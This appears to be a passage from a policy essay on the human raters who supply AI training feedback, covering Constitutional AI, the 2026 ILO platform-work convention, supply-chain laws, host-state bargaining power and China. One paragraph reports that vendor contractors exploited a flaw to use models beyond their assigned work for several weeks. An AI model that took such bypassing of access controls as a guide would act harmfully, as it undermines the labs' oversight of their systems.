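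Okolo and Tano argue more directly for local influence. They object that annotators must often apply American categories, for example when labeling race, and they want data workers to help write the guidelines. But they direct that proposal to the companies, and ask host governments to set standards for wages, job security and working conditions.

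## What could replace host-country raters, and what rules could bind their clients

Competition from other countries limits what a host state can demand, and so does a lab's ability to stop using people for some of the work. An AI model can compare two answers in place of a rater and costs far less. Laws on platform work and supply chains could strengthen host states' bargaining power, because some of these laws would still apply if a lab moved the work to another country.

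### How an AI model rates answers

Anthropic published the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The "constitution" was a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer. In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, generated a critique of each answer based on one of the principles, and rewrote the answer. Anthropic then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers.

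In the second stage, the model produced two answers to each prompt. A judge model received the prompt, both answers and a principle, and returned the probability that answer A was better. That probability replaced a rater's choice in the reward model's training data. If the probability is 80 percent, A's reward under the Bradley–Terry formula is about 1.4 higher than B's, the same gap as when eight out of ten raters pick A.

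Anthropic trained the reward model on about 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. It therefore replaced raters first in judgments about harm, where people from different regions disagree noticeably. Human raters kept some influence, because in some versions the AI judge had been trained on human feedback. But Anthropic chose the principles it applied, and a rater in Manila could not apply her own idea of harm.

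### What labs still buy from people

Anthropic was still paying people to choose between answers in 2026. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists the same three tasks for crowd workers as the Fable 5.1 card described earlier, as quoted by ConductAtlas, which records the wording of company policies. The card for the later Claude Opus 5 still has a section on crowd workers.

People can still have a large amount of rating work even if AI supplies most of the feedback. If a lab went from 300,000 comparisons, all made by people, to 100 million, of which people made 1 percent, the number of human comparisons would more than triple. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a sense of the scale of contractor work. However, a chat is not necessarily a comparison, so the figure does not show how much preference data came from people or what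 share of all feedback was human.

Human raters also create security risks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at its vendors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview. The access lasted several weeks. Such incidents give labs a reason to use fewer people or choose vendors with tighter controls, which could favor supervised offices over platforms.

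The Opus 4.8 card also commits Anthropic to working only with platforms that support fair pay and safe practices "regardless of location". In principle, this private rule would still apply if the work moved to another country. But the detailed standards are in Anthropic's procurement contracts, and ConductAtlas notes that the card does not disclose them. Without access to the standards, a rater or labor ministry can hardly check whether a vendor meets them.

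### Work that depends on local knowledge

AI judges are least able to replace people where written text is scarce or out of date. A model may process formal Swahili well but fail to detect a new insult in Sheng, the fast-changing slang of Nairobi. During an election, an ordinary word can become a coded reference to an ethnic group within days. Someone who follows local conversations could notice the change before it appeared in a model's training data.

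Knowledge of local law is different because much of it is written down. A lab could pay a few Kenyan lawyers to explain how courts treat speech that stirs up ethnic hatred, then give their explanation to an AI model that rates answers. The lab would need the lawyers again when the law changed, but not to rate each answer. This work requires local expertise but creates few jobs, and the experts could live abroad.

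Preference data also remains usable after its raters stop working. If Kenya blocked a lab from hiring raters, the lab could keep training on the comparisons it had already bought. The block would hurt the lab only as much as it needed new data. Kenya would therefore have more power over work that needs constant updating, such as identifying new scams or insults, than over a single large purchase of ordinary comparisons.

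### The new convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labor standards. On June 12, 2026, its annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding international standard for platform work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The convention covers online work such as data labeling, as well as driving and delivery (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

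These were votes by individual delegates, not countries. RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives and other forms of solidarity economy, lists the United States and New Zealand as the governments that voted against, and 11 governments that abstained, including India and Bangladesh. Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela are on neither list, but this does not prove that they voted in favor, because their delegates could have been absent.

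India's employer and worker delegates supported the convention, but its government abstained, according to Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India’s labour laws*. The government had argued that countries needed room to develop their own rules and that early international commitments could constrain a changing industry. Its caution is consistent with its plans for large numbers of data jobs.

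*The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the convention's text. De Stefano advised the workers' side during the negotiations, so his readings of ambiguous passages tend to favor workers. The table shows the provisions that matter most to raters.

| Subject | What a ratifying state must do | Likely effect for a rater on a platform |
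|---|---|---|
| Employment status (Article 9) | Ensure that classification depends mainly on the facts of the work | A contract that calls her self-employed does not settle the question |
| Pay (Article 10) | Ensure full and timely payment of what is due, and at least any applicable minimum wage for employees | Help with late or missing pay, but no guaranteed minimum if she is self-employed |
| Automated management (Articles 13 and 15) | Require platforms to disclose automated systems, explain serious adverse decisions and offer reviews of some of them | She can ask why software withheld her pay or closed her account |
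| Loss of an account (Article 17) | Prohibit suspension or closure on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds | Protection from some closures, but no right to continued work |

The main compromise was on minimum pay, according to Vogt, a lawyer at the Solidarity Center, a labor rights organization. States must consider a minimum for self-employed workers but do not have to introduce one. That could leave a large gap in India, which Policy Circle reports has no national earnings floor for gig workers outside employment law. The state of Jharkhand has a floor, but it is based on the time and distance of a task, and distance doesn't apply to someone rating text at home.

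The rule on timely payment covers only amounts due under national law, collective agreements or contracts. Some platforms make payment depend on the client's approval, so they could argue that they owe nothing for rejected work. A rater who received 30 cents for a $2 task would have a strong claim if the platform had accepted her work, but a weaker one if the contract let the client reject it without giving a reason.

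### Screening and withdrawal under the convention

The rules on automated decisions could affect which raters' judgments influence a chatbot. Suppose software closes a rater's account because she often disagrees with a lab's expected answers. Under Article 15, she could request a written explanation and a review with "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano argues that the reviewer must be able to consider her side and reverse the decision. She might then show that she had followed the instructions correctly or that the expected answer was based on a mistake about her language.

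The review might not let her challenge the lab's values. If the lab wanted raters to follow an American definition of hate speech, a reviewer could conclude that the software had applied it correctly. Article 15 also does not clearly cover people who fail an entry test before starting work, or judgments that a lab pays for but leaves out of its training data. Platforms could resist disclosing the expected answers by citing Article 24, which requires states to protect commercially sensitive information.

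These reviews would cost little. Suppose a platform has 10,000 raters in a country, closes 5 percent of their accounts each year and spends half an hour on each review, at $10 an hour. The reviews would cost $2,500 a year, or 25 cents per rater. A state with little bargaining power could require them without giving the platform much financial reason to leave, though the platform might object more to revealing how its systems work.

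The convention would probably not have stopped Remotasks from leaving Kenya. Article 15 applies to decisions by automated systems, but managers normally decide whether to leave a country. Article 17 could help if the withdrawal was discriminatory or otherwise unlawful. But a company can have lawful commercial reasons to leave, and the convention does not require it to keep offering tasks.

### Which workers and which country's law

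The definition of a platform fits companies such as Remotasks, which use software to organize online tasks. It is harder to apply to office-based outsourcing, because Article 1 requires the company to organize or facilitate work at a client's request "using automated decision-making systems". A firm whose supervisors assign tasks and check the results would probably fall outside the definition, but one whose software does both might fall within it.

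An outsourcing firm could also count as an intermediary if it supplied workers to a platform. SEPI, the Philippine company linked to Remotasks, would fit that description. Sama worked directly for Meta, so its staff would be covered in this way only if a court treated Meta's systems for managing their work as a platform. The convention is therefore most useful for self-employed raters, whereas Kenya's bill mainly concerns employees of outsourcing firms.

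The same limit affects the Philippines. Ecaldre (2026), in *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention*, reports that the BPO Industry Employees Network (BIEN), which represents outsourcing workers, welcomed the convention and called on the country to ratify it. Ratification would most benefit Filipinos who work for online platforms, and BIEN members employed in ordinary call centers might gain little directly.

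Under Article 19, the law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" govern the terms of cross-border work. A rater in Manila who works for a Californian platform would therefore normally rely on Philippine law. But the article allows exceptions in national law and international agreements, and courts must take the contract into account, so a platform could argue that a clause choosing California law should prevail.

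De Stefano rejects that reading. Article 21 requires easy access to fair dispute resolution, and a rater with a $50 claim can't realistically sue in California. In his view, the two articles together prevent a contract from making her rights unenforceable. The argument is reasonable, but no court has had time to settle it. The negotiators also agreed on parts of Article 19 in private, so there is little record of what governments thought "preferably" meant.

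A rater who wins a case in Manila may still need a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment if the platform has no money or staff in the Philippines. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency, summarizes the convention as preventing platforms from avoiding it by operating across borders. That is true of a ratifying state's legal duties toward workers on its territory, but a platform can still avoid the convention by moving the work to a state that has not ratified it.

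A rater in Nairobi who disguises her location by using an Ohio account still works in Kenya, so Kenyan law should ideally apply. But to claim its protection, she would have to reveal that she had broken the platform's rules.

### Ratification and enforcement

The convention binds only states that ratify it. It needs two ratifications to enter into force, and ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second, so this one is unlikely to bind any state before mid-2027. No host state is known to have ratified it. Unions in Mauritius were still asking their government to do so in September 2026, according to BWI's *Mauritius*.

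Dragstra (2026) writes in *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* that countries have 12 to 18 months to decide. The ILO's constitution requires governments to submit a new convention to their legislature or other competent authority within that period, but it does not require them to ratify it, and many never do. The ILO's 2019 convention on violence and harassment took two years to enter into force, and 55 states had ratified it by 2026.

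MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu write in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers* that the United States is unlikely to ratify the convention. This matters because most of the known vendors to large technology companies have their headquarters there. Kenya or India could still regulate those vendors' work on its own territory but could not count on American authorities to help.

The ILO cannot fine a platform. Le Poidevin reports for Reuters that members can submit complaints, which may lead to investigations and pressure on governments. Individuals may be able to sue a platform once their country has ratified the convention and put it into national law. The ILO ran out of time to adopt a planned recommendation with more detailed guidance, which leaves governments more freedom to choose weak rules.

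Some workers' organizations think the text is too weak. GIPSWU, an Indian gig workers' union, called it a compromise that leaves "too much discretion with governments" (Counterview, 2026). But that discretion could also make ratification easier. A host state worried about losing jobs might accept cheap requirements, such as explanations for closed accounts, before agreeing to a minimum rate for self-employed raters.

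### Rules in clients' home countries

A rule in the client's own country or main market can be harder to avoid than a host-country rule, because it still applies if the client moves the work from Nairobi to Manila. The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, for example, requires very large companies to look for and address serious human rights and environmental harms in their supply chains. For a technology company, those harms could include unsafe conditions or illegally low pay at a data vendor.

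The EU narrowed the directive in early 2026. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are large enough to be covered, but whether a newer lab is covered would depend on its European sales. Companies do not have to comply until July 2029. The amendments also removed a common EU rule on civil liability, so a rater's ability to sue in Europe would depend more on national law.

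US Senator Bernie Moreno's HIRE Act, introduced in September 2025, would impose a 25 percent tax on payments to foreign providers for services that benefit American consumers. At the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid Sama, the tax would have been about $3.13, more than the labelers took home. None of that money would have gone to Kenya or the workers. The tax would make raters in every host country more expensive, which would encourage labs to use American raters or AI instead.

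The Keep Call Centers in America Act, also introduced in 2025, would withhold some federal support from companies that move call centers abroad. It is less relevant to rating because rating is not customer service. Both bills went to congressional committees and will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### What would give a host state leverage

A host state can raise the cost of raters only until the lab's best alternative becomes cheaper. If the state's demands add p dollars to the cost of an hour's work, the most it can add without losing the work is

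$$p_{\max} = \min_j\,(c_j + q_j + s_j) - c_h$$

c_h is the current cost of an hour's work in the host state, and j stands for each alternative, such as another country or an AI judge. c_j is the alternative's cost for the same amount of work, q_j is the cost to the lab of any loss in quality, and s_j is the cost of switching to it, spread over the hours of work. The alternative with the lowest total of these three costs sets the limit.

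Suppose Kenyan raters compare Swahili answers for $12 an hour. Tanzanian raters would do equally good work for $13, plus $1 in switching costs. An AI judge would cost $1 and nothing to switch to, but its mistakes would cost the lab another $25. Tanzania is the cheaper alternative at $14, so Kenya can add at most $2 to the cost of its raters without giving the lab a financial reason to switch.

Scarce skills therefore help a state only if they are also scarce in other countries. In this example, speaking Swahili makes Kenyan raters hard to replace with an AI judge, but not with Tanzanian raters. A skill can also lose its value as AI improves, even if no other country has it.

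*Costly switching* would raise the limit, but labs have made switching cheaper by using several vendors. New raters still have to learn a lab's instructions, and buyers expect to discard more of the data from early batches. A lab that discarded 30 percent of the data from the first two weeks of a six-week, $500,000 contract would lose about $50,000. That loss would be a real obstacle to moving a small project but would matter much less if the work continued for years.

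*Joint action* would prevent labs from avoiding one host's requirements by moving to another. If Tanzania adopted the same requirements as Kenya, the AI judge would become the cheapest alternative, at $26. Kenya could then add up to $14 in costs, and Tanzania, whose raters cost $1 more, could add up to $13. But joint action would not protect hosts from automation. If better AI reduced the cost of the judge's mistakes from $25 to $12, Kenya's limit would fall to $1 and Tanzania's to zero.

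Such an agreement would also be hard to maintain, because either country could attract the other's work by quietly dropping the requirements. Wide ratification of the ILO convention could help by making some of those requirements a common minimum. Kenya and Tanzania could negotiate through the East African Community, to which both belong, but neither is known to have proposed joint terms for data work.

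The last condition is *a government willing to risk the jobs*. A Philippine rule limited to data platforms would put few jobs at risk directly, but officials may fear it would also alarm call center clients. Kenya's government has tried to reassure clients rather than risk the jobs.

### The Chinese case

China's government treats data labeling as an industry to plan and finance. In 2024 it selected seven cities, including Chengdu, Hefei and Datong, as data-labeling bases. A national plan published in January 2025 aims for the industry to grow more than 20 percent a year through 2027 and calls for financial support. Chinese labs are major customers, so the industry depends much less on American companies than Kenya's does.

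China also has influence over raters' instructions, which the other host states are not known to have sought. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to write clear labeling rules, train labelers and check samples of their work. The rules also require AI services available to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". A rater in Datong may therefore apply government priorities by following a company's instructions, whatever her own opinions.

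The four conditions only partly explain this influence. China's workers have scarce skills, since Chinese labs need people who understand the language and the government's political limits. Labs can't easily move that work elsewhere, but they can move some other labeling, and Chinese companies already hire Kenyans to label videos. China doesn't need joint action with other hosts to regulate its own labs. The government also risks less by imposing rules, because a Chinese lab can't easily leave its home country and largest market.

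China's power comes mainly from its authority over the companies that build and sell the models. It could require the same values in their products even if every rater lived abroad. India's large number of chatbot users gives it a weaker version of this advantage, while Kenya has neither a comparable market nor major labs of its own.

A smaller host state could still buy preference data itself. For about half a million dollars, the price of a small commercial contract, Kenya could commission data in Swahili and other local languages. It could choose the raters, pay them properly and publish the instructions. Labs could ignore the data, but they might use it if it improved their products at little cost. If they did, Kenya would have some influence over how models answer its citizens without threatening anyone's job.
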